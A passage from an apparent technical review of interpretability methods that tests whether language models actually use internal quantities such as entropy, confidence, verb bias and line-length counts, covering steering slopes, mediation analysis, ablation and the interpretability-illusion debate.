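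Without steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. G. then steered layers 0 to 28 along the main direction of variation in the centroids for the entropy of the next prediction. This prediction is one token further ahead than the one used in the slope test. Steering strongly toward low entropy at every token raised both probabilities to about 0.99, while steering strongly toward high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

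The effect depended on which tokens were steered. Steering only the tokens before the summary toward low entropy raised the probability for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary itself, in either direction, made the model deny writing its own summaries. G. traced about 90% of the effect of the entropy direction to the part it shared with a running average of entropy over earlier tokens. The model may therefore rely on how predictable the whole context has been rather than on its uncertainty at one token.

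So at least one entropy-related direction can strongly affect what this model does. This doesn't contradict the flat slopes, which involved a different feature, different layers and a different output, or the prefill result, because judging a summary in the user's message is a different task from checking one's own reply against an intention. But being able to steer the model's verdicts with this direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it to reach them. At the strongest settings the model gave the same verdict on everything, so steering had overridden its ability to tell the summaries apart. The model also says it didn't write famous texts that it has memorised, even though its entropy is very low when it reads them, so it can't be relying on low entropy alone.

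Two other studies have changed output entropy by steering. Rahn et al. (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, built a steering vector by averaging activations with weights based on entropy. It reliably increased the entropy of an agent's choice of actions and made the agent explore more. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine text over many steps, and edited their internal representation of how far the process had gone. This raised or lowered output entropy, depending on the direction of the edit, although later layers gradually undid part of it. Both studies show that steering can move a model's uncertainty in a chosen direction, but neither tests the representation behind the slopes of 0.011 and 0.035.

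In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to steering token-level entropy itself. They trained probes to rank activations by next-token entropy in two Qwen maths models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a model's entropy rose above a threshold, they moved its activation toward a lower-entropy readout and let it choose the next token again. On two sets of maths problems, accuracy improved in five of the six model-dataset combinations, by up to 1.8 percentage points.

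Zhang and colleagues measured the number of correct answers rather than output entropy, so there is no slope to compare. The evidence that the direction matters is also weak. Across the six combinations, steering corrected 88 answers and spoiled 63, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 on a simple sign test. On one dataset of 500 problems, steering toward low entropy gained nine correct answers, but steering the opposite way also gained two. In one set of runs, they applied the probe again after each edit and confirmed that the readout had fallen by the intended amount, to within 0.0001 on average. The same check would have strengthened the original entropy test.

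## Tests for outputs in different units from the quantity

Most represented quantities have no corresponding output in the same units, so the slope-one criterion doesn't apply to them. The natural slope can replace it only if the researcher can vary the quantity through the input without changing much else, which is often impossible.

Researchers have therefore relied on predictions that hold whatever the size of the effect. They check whether stronger steering always moves the output further, whether reversing the quantity reverses its effect, or whether the effect passes through an expected intermediate step. They also remove the quantity and check whether only the outputs that depend on it get worse.

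### Rank order

The weakest prediction is that the output keeps moving in the same direction as the steering gets stronger. Heinzerling and Inui tested this in March 2024 by steering Llama 2 13B along the components they had found for birth year, elevation and other numeric properties. For each component they tried 80 strengths, covering the range of values in their data. They added the shift at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name, then asked a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They repeated this for 100 people or places they hadn't used to find the components.

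They scored the results with Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the steering strengths and the ranks of the model's answers. *ρ* is 1 if every increase in strength gives a later year, and about 0 if strength and year are unrelated.

Steering along the fifth component moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year (actually 1902) from 1880 at one extreme to 2012 at the other, with a *ρ* of 0.98. The average *ρ* across the held-out people and places was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation.

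These are high scores, but *ρ* doesn't measure how far the answer moves. When Heinzerling and Inui steered the population of Zittau, a German town, the answer went from 40,000 without steering to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth, at the strongest setting, and *ρ* was still 0.98. The score can also be high when some answers are out of order. When they steered Popper's birth year along the first birth-year component, the answer fell to 1619 at moderately negative strengths and then went back up to 1815 at the most negative one, with a *ρ* of 0.91.

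Elevation is the most surprising case because it was slightly easier to control than birth year, even though the model's answers about elevation were hard to predict from its activations. The best regression accounted for only 43% of the variance in those answers (*R*² = 0.43), compared with at least 79% for the other five properties in that test.

The two results are compatible. *R*² depends on differences between places, so if the activation along the elevation direction also varies between places for reasons unrelated to elevation, the predictions get worse and *R*² falls. The steering test compares each place only with itself, so those differences stay constant and don't lower *ρ*.

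The direction may instead carry something more general, such as whether a number is large or small. Steering along it would then raise the model's answer to almost any numeric question. Heinzerling and Inui tested for this by steering along the direction for one property and asking about another. Steering along birth-year directions changed the answers about death year, with a correlation of 0.68.

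That spill-over was common, though some of it is reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others, so most of the effect wasn't specific to the target. The 13B model separated the properties better, at 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a shared representation of small and large numbers, which it converts into a year or a height depending on the question.

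The answer to a birth-year question is itself a year, so a slope-one test would have been possible here. The regression could have converted each shift into a predicted number of years, and if the model fully used the direction, its answer should have moved by about that number. Heinzerling and Inui instead measured strength in units of the component, and said they had no principled way to choose the values. Their test therefore shows that these directions can control the order of the answers, but it can't show how far the answer moves for each year of change in the represented value.

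### Reversing and flattening a slope

Zhou and colleagues found a more demanding test for verb bias, the 0-to-1 score described earlier. A score of 1 means the model always prefers "gave a book to her".

Suppose a verb's represented bias, *b*, affects some later output in a straight line:

output = *A* + *sb*

The size of *s* is unknown, and there is no reason for it to be 1. The equation still predicts how a plot of the output against each verb's original bias will change when the researcher edits the representation.

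| Edit | Represented bias | Predicted output | Slope across verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *b* | *A* + *sb* | *s* |
| Flip | 1 − *b* | *A* + *s* − *sb* | −*s* |
| Set every verb to 0 | 0 | *A* | 0 |
| Set every verb to 1 | 1 | *A* + *s* | 0 |

Flipping the bias should reverse the slope, and giving every verb the same bias should flatten it. Merely damaging the activation might also flatten the slope but is unlikely to reverse it. The equation also implies that the unedited and flipped lines should cross at a bias of 0.5, and that the two flat lines should be *s* apart.

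Their output measure was based on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a grammatical construction one has just read. They gave Llama 2 13B several sentences with the same verb and the same construction, took the activation at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged over ten such sets to get a steering vector. They then added this vector at the verb of a new sentence, which had a different verb and no examples before it. They measured how strongly the model preferred the "to" version of this sentence, using 250 pairs of sentences for each of 22 verbs.

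Vectors from layer 15 onward produced ordinary priming. Those taken from "to" sentences made the model more likely to use "to", and those from the other construction made it less likely. Priming verbs that favour "to" also pushed the new sentence further toward "to".

This slope became negative when Zhou and colleagues flipped the bias in the vectors, and nearly zero when they set every verb's bias to 0 or to 1. In all four conditions, vectors from "to" sentences still produced a stronger preference for "to" than vectors from the other construction. The edit therefore changed the effect of the verb's bias without erasing the effect of the construction.

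This is good evidence that later layers respond to the bias carried by the vector. The reversal is more convincing than the flattening. The flattening edit set every verb's bias to 0 or 1, the most extreme values possible, and such a strong edit may have overwhelmed the differences between verbs. Setting every verb's bias to a typical value, such as 0.5, would be a better test.

The evidence is also weaker in early layers. Zhou and colleagues could change the output by editing bias at layer 5, but their regression ranked held-out verbs poorly in layers 0 to 7. The correlation between predicted and true bias reached about 0.8 only around layer 10. At layer 5, the edit may have worked by changing information about particular verbs instead of a general representation of bias.

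The test also doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the quantity, because Zhou and colleagues added the edited vector to a sentence where the model wouldn't normally have that activation.

### An error signal that the vectors carried but didn't use

The same vectors contained a quantity that could control the output when edited but didn't have its expected effect when left unedited. People adapt more to a construction when it surprises them. For example, if a verb usually appears with "to", seeing it without "to" has a stronger effect on the next sentence. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that language models behave similarly when the example sentences are in the prompt.

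To look for a signal that might cause this, they defined an error:

*e* = *b* − *u*

where *u* is 1 if the example used "to" and 0 if it didn't. A verb with a bias of 0.9 gives an error of −0.1 in a "to" sentence, which is close to what the model expected, and 0.9 in the other construction. A positive error should push the next sentence away from "to".

The error was easy to read from the vectors, with a correlation between predicted and actual errors that peaked at 0.91 in layers 17 to 23 for verbs left out of the fit. Editing the error changed the output as expected from layer 15 onward. At layer 10, the same edit had no clear effect, although a probe could already identify which construction the examples had used.

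But with the unedited vectors, surprising examples didn't cause more priming, which is the behaviour the error signal was supposed to explain. The slope of the output against verb bias was positive, and it would have been negative if surprising examples had caused more priming. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode the error signal but that the model doesn't use it when producing the next sentence.

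This conclusion applies to the vectors and may not apply to the whole model. With real examples in the prompt, the model does show the surprise effect, so it may compute or use the error in a way that adding one vector at one token doesn't reproduce. Zhou and colleagues took their vectors at the verb, which comes before the words that identify the sentence's construction. They suggest looking at later tokens as well.

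It is also hard to edit the error without editing something else. Among examples with the same construction, *e* and *b* differ only by a constant, so both rank the verbs identically. Between constructions, much of the variation in *e* comes from *u*. An edit meant to change the error may therefore partly change the represented construction, which already strongly affects the output.

### Following the effect through an intermediate step

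Another approach measures an intermediate variable between the steering and the output. If steering works by changing a model's confidence, confidence should change first and account for the change in behaviour. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through that variable.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied this to a model's decision to answer or abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. Every question had a correct answer, but they told the model that some might not and that it should choose the fifth option if unsure.

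They made a steering vector from questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they calculated a margin:

*m* = *C*(best answer) − *C*(abstain)

where *C* is the probability the model gave an option, after an adjustment to make the probabilities match its accuracy more closely. The vector was the average activation for 25 questions with high margins minus the average for 25 with low margins. They scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the activations at each layer, multiplied it by a strength of up to 2 in either direction, and added it at the last token of the prompt.

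On 500 new questions, the model abstained on 28.2% without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The steered rates are averages over separate tests at layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting, so the extra answers were somewhat less accurate.

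Kumaran and colleagues then split the effect into parts:

*c* ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *c*′

Here *c* is the total effect of one unit of steering strength on abstention. Each *a* is the effect of steering on an intermediate step, and each *b* is the effect of that step on abstention with the other terms held constant. The product *ab* estimates the effect that passes through the step, and *c*′ is the remaining effect. Effects on abstention are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of abstaining to the probability of answering.

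The first step was the shift in confidence from abstaining toward the best answer. The second was a change in policy, that is, in how likely the model was to abstain at a given confidence in its best answer.

| Route | Effect of steering on the step | Effect of the step on abstention | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Change in policy | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
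| Everything else | – | – | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total effect | – | – | −0.82 | 100% |

The shares add up to about 132%. Kumaran and colleagues explain that they needn't add up to 100%, because log-odds aren't linear in probability. The 67.1% is therefore best read as a rough sign that the confidence shift was the largest route, not as two-thirds of a fixed whole.

A more serious problem is that the vector came from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may represent a preference for answering instead of the model's confidence that its answer is right. The average abstention probability was 0.12 for high-margin questions and 0.27 for low-margin ones, so steering along the difference between the two groups would probably change abstention even if the model had no separate representation of confidence.

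The intermediate step has a similar problem, because it is the change in the same margin *m*. Gemma always gave its most likely option, so it abstained whenever the margin after steering was below zero. That means

margin after steering = margin before steering + confidence shift

and the two numbers on the right determine whether the model abstains. Suppose a question starts with probabilities of 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. A vector that does nothing except favour the token for "abstain" might change these to 0.30 and 0.40. The "confidence shift" is then −0.22, the new margin is −0.10, and the model abstains. The analysis would attribute much of this effect to confidence, although the vector has nothing to do with confidence.

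A better intermediate measure would be taken separately from the output it is supposed to explain. The researcher could apply a confidence probe to a later layer, or steer the model the same way in a separate run and ask how confident it is. Even then, something else that steering changes might affect both confidence and abstention. The researcher sets the steering strength but not the model's confidence, so the link between confidence and abstention is still a correlation.

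Other results from the same paper make it more plausible that models use confidence. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers without the option to abstain, then ran it again with that option. An increase of 0.1 in the earlier confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in abstention. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic. Measuring confidence in a separate run avoids the overlap with abstention, but the result is correlational and comes from a different model.

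### Confidence directions found before the option to abstain

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), a follow-up, partly answers the objection to the vector. Gemma 4 31B first answered each question and, in a separate run, rated its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It later had to decide whether to show the answer to a user or abstain.

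Kumaran took activations from just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. One vector was the difference between activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, and another was the difference between activations for answers to which the model had given high and low probability. At layers 31 to 40, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.35 to 0.48, so they overlapped only partly.

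To separate them, Kumaran removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*p*)*p*

where *v* is the stated-confidence vector and *p* is the answer-probability vector scaled to length 1. At a cosine of 0.4, this removes 16% of the squared length of *v*, so most of the vector remains.

Steering toward low stated confidence with *v*′ increased abstention on 200 new questions. Steering toward high stated confidence reduced it by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering with the part of the answer-probability vector that was perpendicular to stated confidence also changed abstention. Neither vector came from a contrast involving the option to abstain. The use of such a contrast was the main weakness of the earlier experiment.

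But the follow-up also gives a reason to doubt that stated confidence measures how likely the answer is to be right. A probe of the activations just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later abstain, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. Kumaran interprets stated confidence mainly as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. If so, the stated-confidence vector may carry a preference for answering, even though the prompt hadn't yet offered any alternative.

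The steering was also strong, at 12% of the activation's length, twice the highest setting in the Gemma 3 experiment. Kumaran chose the smallest strength that reliably changed behaviour, so finding an effect is partly a result of that choice, but the choice doesn't explain why the two directions had opposite effects. In Gemma 3, the two confidence vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, and Kumaran didn't try to separate them. The follow-up therefore supports the general claim that confidence-related directions affect abstention, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the mediation result for Gemma 3.

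### Removing or replacing a count

When a quantity matters for only one kind of output, a researcher can test whether the model uses it by removing it and checking which predictions get worse. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies this test to Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in the current line. The model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, and it has to compute the count because its input is tokens rather than characters.

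A linear probe could read the count almost perfectly after the first layer (*R*² = 0.985). But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisted curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them.

Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's components in the count's subspace at one early layer. For comparison, they did the same with a random subspace of the same dimension. Zeroing the count's subspace made the model much worse at predicting the next token when that token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

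The random subspace is a fairly weak comparison, because it would usually contain less of the activation's natural variation than the count's subspace, so removing it changes the activation less. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence. If removing the count's subspace had damaged the model in general, its predictions of other tokens should have gotten worse too.

Ablation shows that the model depends on something in this subspace, but not that the model uses it as a count. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one count with another in the activations for a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". As in the weekday experiment by Gupta and colleagues, they subtracted the average activation for the original value, 42, and added the average for another. They did this at three neighbouring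 early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens six characters apart, as in the original text. Changing the represented count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed it only within the six-dimensional subspace.

In this experiment, the input is a number of characters and the output is a probability, so the benchmark is the count at which the output should change rather than a slope. With the space before it, "aluminum" takes up nine characters, so it fits only if the line already has 41 characters or fewer. If the model uses the count, the probability of a line break should rise around 42. The rise should be gradual, because Gurnee and colleagues' count probes had a typical error of 5 characters.

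A quantity's geometry may be clearest at one layer and its causal effect strongest at another. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the average activations for different counts form a smooth spiral at layers 18 to 22. The subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve was less distinct. A researcher who chose the layer with the clearest curve would have underestimated how much the model depends on the count.

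Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, repeated the ablation at different points while a small model learned to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the count's subspace had no effect. As the curve for the count formed, removing the subspace made the model increasingly less likely to predict a line break.

The early result is a useful check that the ablation doesn't automatically harm the model. But it isn't an example of a readable but unused count, because the curve hadn't formed yet. The model also couldn't predict line breaks accurately at that point, so it had little performance to lose. The gradual increase in damage is more informative because it accompanied the growth of the representation.

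Replacing a representation can fail to change the output even when the model probably uses that representation. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training sharpened the model's internal representation of the numbers involved and raised accuracy from 36.3% to over 70%. When they copied only the sharper number features into the original model, accuracy rose to 37.3%. Replacing a random subspace of the same size gave about the same accuracy.

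Sharpening these features wasn't enough to fix the model's mistakes, but this doesn't show that the model ignores them, since earlier work had identified them as part of how it does the calculation. Copying the 16 directions where the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the improvement. A substitution tests only the difference between the old and new values, so it is most informative when that difference should clearly change the answer, as with the line that was or wasn't full.

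### Slopes per unit of steering strength

Many studies summarise steering with the change in output per unit of steering strength, a slope often called a steerability score. For example, Tan and colleagues' slopes, described earlier, are in logits per unit of strength. These scores are useful for comparing prompts or datasets under the same vector, but their size doesn't show how much a model uses a quantity.

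The reason is that the slope combines two effects:

output change per unit of strength = (quantity change per unit of strength) × (output change per unit of quantity)

Only the last term describes how the model uses the quantity. The one before it depends on how the researcher scaled the vector.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the total effect was −0.82 log-odds per unit of steering strength, so each extra unit multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 0.44. One unit was 3% of the activation's typical length. If it had been 6%, the same data would have given a slope of −1.64, so the size of the slope doesn't measure how fully the model uses confidence.

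The output's unit also affects how symmetrical the response to steering appears. Compared with no steering, the strongest low-confidence setting raised abstention by 38 percentage points, and the strongest high-confidence setting lowered it by 21. In log-odds, the two changes were nearly equal in size, at 1.62 and 1.65. The percentage-point changes differ more because the model abstained on only 28.2% of questions without steering, which left less room for the rate to fall than to rise.

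Dose-response measures describe the whole curve instead of a single slope. A common one is the strength needed to reach half of the maximum effect, or some fixed level of the output. On the straight line implied by Kumaran and colleagues' figures, the model would abstain on half the questions at a strength of about −1.14, or 3.4% of the activation's length. This measure is easier to interpret than a slope if the response is S-shaped, and it could help someone choose a setting. But like a slope, it depends on the length of the vector.

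Dividing the slope by the measured change in the represented quantity removes this dependence, and the researcher can then compare the result with the natural slope.

Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests how to do this for confidence. They told four models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Confidence and the threshold are both percentages, so if a model follows this instruction perfectly, raising both by one point should not change whether it abstains. The expected ratio between the sizes of their effects is therefore 1.

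The measured ratios were 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma 3. In GPT-4o, a one-point rise in confidence therefore offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold. These ratios come from natural differences in confidence between questions, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't combine the thresholds with steering.

Combining them would give the steering test a benchmark. The researcher could steer Gemma 3 at several thresholds, measure how many points of threshold each unit of steering offsets, and use a separate confidence readout to measure how many points of confidence that unit adds. If the model uses the steered representation the way it uses confidence in general, the ratio of the two should be near Gemma's natural value of 0.66.

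## Checking a positive result and a null result

A benchmark for the slope gives the expected change in the output, but not the reason the output changed or stayed the same. Steering can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use the quantity, or fail to change it even if the model does. A few extra experiments can rule out most of the alternative explanations for either result.

### Damage from large pushes

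If the researcher is measuring entropy or accuracy, the general damage from a large push can look like a response to the steered quantity.

Steering both ways by the same distance helps to separate the two. If Δ₊ is the change in output after steering up and Δ₋ is the change after steering down, then

directional part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2

non-directional part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

Suppose steering up raises output entropy by 0.3 nats and steering down lowers it by 0.1. The directional part is 0.2 nats and the non-directional part is 0.1. Damage could explain the non-directional part, but so could the lower limit of 0 on entropy, if entropy in these contexts was already near 0 before steering.

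The researcher should also steer by the same distance in random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents, so it often has little effect and is easy to beat. A harder comparison uses the difference between two ordinary activations, or a centroid displacement for an unrelated quantity, rescaled to the same length. More comparisons make a chance win less likely. If the tested direction were no better than the others, it would beat all of 3 random directions 25% of the time, but all of 19 only 5% of the time.

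### Directions that carry another property

A direction can pass both checks even if the model doesn't use the target property, because the direction also carries a second property that the model does use. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two measures that help detect this. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties.

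They tested edits on BERT, which had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. The other property was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"), which shouldn't affect the verb. They trained separate probes to check the edits, using sentences in which the two numbers were independent. For an edit that should make the subject plural,

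completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's prediction and a certain "plural"

selectivity = 1 − (change in the other probe's prediction)/(largest possible change)

For a property with two values, the distance is the difference in probability. Canby and colleagues' reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low. The table gives the results for four of their methods at BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

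| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push across the boundary of linear probes (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Remove the directions linear probes use (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove a small subspace that linear probes need (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored well on both measures, and strengthening an edit past a certain point reduced its selectivity. A low selectivity score is a reason to test whether the side effect caused the change in output, but it doesn't prove that it did.

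Both measures extend easily to graded quantities. Completeness becomes the measured change in the readout divided by the intended change. To measure selectivity, the researcher compares readouts of other quantities before and after steering. In the entropy test, those quantities might include the incoming token's surprise and its position in the text. If one of these readouts changes, the researcher can remove that quantity's direction from the steering vector, as Kumaran did with the two confidence vectors, and repeat the test.

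Probes detect only the side effects that the researcher thought to look for. Measuring how much steering changes predictions on unrelated prompts is a broader check. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, divided the rise in a target token's probability by the average change in predictions on 50 such prompts. For arithmetic questions in Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer Billa's method recommended and 0.094 at the middle layer.

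### Pathways that are idle in normal operation

Sometimes steering along a direction changes the output by activating a part of the model that ordinary inputs never activate, like the coordinate that stayed at 0 in the earlier toy model. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, *d*, equals the input *x*, but no later layer uses it. The second, *m*, is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but changing it would change the output. The activation is (0, 0) when *x* = 0 and (2, 0) when *x* = 2, and the output is the same for both.

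A researcher now tests the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 by patching, which replaces the activation's value along *v* with the value from another input. The value along *v* is 0 when *x* = 0 and √2 when *x* = 2, so patching the value from *x* = 2 into the activation for *x* = 0 adds √2 × *v* = (1, 1). This raises *m* to 1 and moves the output by 1. The direction also predicts *x* perfectly, but that correlation comes entirely from *d*, while the patch affects the output only through *m*. Steering by the centroid difference, (2, 0), does not change the output.

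*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Its example is a small network with hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), whose output is twice the second value plus the third. Because the second value is always 0, the output equals the third value, *x*. Yet patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input *x*′ changes the output from *x* to *x*′. A plot of the output against the target value would have a slope of 1, so a misleading direction can pass the slope-one test.

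Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To answer, the model uses information about which name came first. They looked for a direction that carries this information using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended.

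They searched the neurons of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream just after that layer. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributed little to the task. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the model no longer preferred the right name on average, and a larger reduction means that it preferred the wrong one.

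| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the main attention heads for the task ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
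| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, patching one direction nearly halved the preference, while patching the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries information that the model normally uses.

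Makelov and colleagues expect many MLPs to contain misleading directions. If a quantity passes through the residual stream, an MLP that reads the stream will have neurons that correlate with that quantity. The MLP's output weights also let it write in almost any direction, including the one that later layers read. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a misleading direction with an even stronger effect.

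### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores can make a sound direction fail the test. In the small network, the third hidden value carries *x*, but after this removal, patching along the remaining part has only 20% of the original effect. Going from *x* = 1 to *x*′ = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

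Their criticism holds for this network, because the same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, which is more than it leaves the sound direction. If the researcher rescales what remains of each direction to length 1 before patching, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction. But this network is an unusually hard case, because its output depends on only one direction in the hidden values.

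Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, since they flipped about 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream. They point out that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial, as when a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. The reduction here isn't trivial, though, because GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower this to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

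The whole-activation result is the most useful for deciding whether the model normally uses the MLP, because it avoids the dispute about how to split a direction. Swapping in everything that differed between the two prompts did not weaken the preference. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the MLP might carry the information and cancel out, but they consider this unlikely.

### How often steering uses an idle pathway

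Centroid steering is less prone to this problem than DAS, because the researcher doesn't choose the direction by its effect on the output. If *m* is 0 on every ordinary input, it is also 0 in every centroid. But steering well beyond the natural range can still activate an idle pathway, such as a neuron that fires only above a level ordinary activations never reach.

Such departures are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular methods, including DAS and shifts by a difference of means, moved activations away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes harmless departures, which have no effect on later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the model may not care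 which pathway produces the behavior.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

Measuring the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one did not help identify misleading successes. On a task about gendered pronouns, this measure scored 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the valid edits were.

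A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that led to the same output. They repeated the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. On the three larger models, it was 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

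In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a verb-agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen made DAS search outside the subspace that carried the main signal. Such idle pathways therefore seem rare unless an optimiser searches for them, although the test could have missed pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

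The same test would work for an entropy experiment. The researcher would record each neuron's activation range on ordinary contexts with similar output entropy, repeat the steering while keeping activations within those ranges, and check whether the slope persists.

### An example: the direction for language

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (August 2026) applied most of these checks to the direction that separates two languages in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each layer, Srivastav chose the principal component that best separated sentences in the two languages. One unit of steering strength was the average distance between the languages along that component.

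The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output at layer 18 of 24, with a strength of 5.

| Prompt language | No steering | Steering toward the other language | Random direction, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The direction worked both ways, and random directions had almost no effect. In Llama's late layers, however, random directions caused some drift between languages, so the same steering result would be less convincing there. A strength of 5 is five times the natural distance between the languages. Strengths of 2 and 3 worked at some layers, but they also exceed that distance.

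The coherence check changed which layer looked best. At layer 24, every strength above zero turned nearly all of the output into Chinese, but the text tended to become repetitive. At layer 17, a strength of 3 produced text that was 95% Chinese characters, with little repetition.

The evidence on side effects is mixed. When Srivastav steered one of Llama's Spanish refusals toward English, the model still refused, but in English. Srivastav concludes that steering preserves meaning, but one of the published examples contradicts this. Given a Chinese passage about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, unsteered Qwen correctly wrote that Dylan won the 2016 prize. After steering toward English at layer 18, it wrote that he had never received the prize. A small model might make that mistake in English even without steering, so the steered answer should be compared with the model's unsteered answer to an English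 version of the prompt.

Removing the language component at layer 24, the last layer, reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, and Qwen mostly wrote English instead. The output therefore depends on the component at that layer, but almost any direction that separates Chinese tokens from English ones would matter there, because the activation directly determines the next token. Removing the component at early or middle layers had no effect. The steering results show that the direction can control the language from the middle of the model, but the evidence that Qwen normally relies on it comes only from the last layer.

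### Steering at the wrong layer or token

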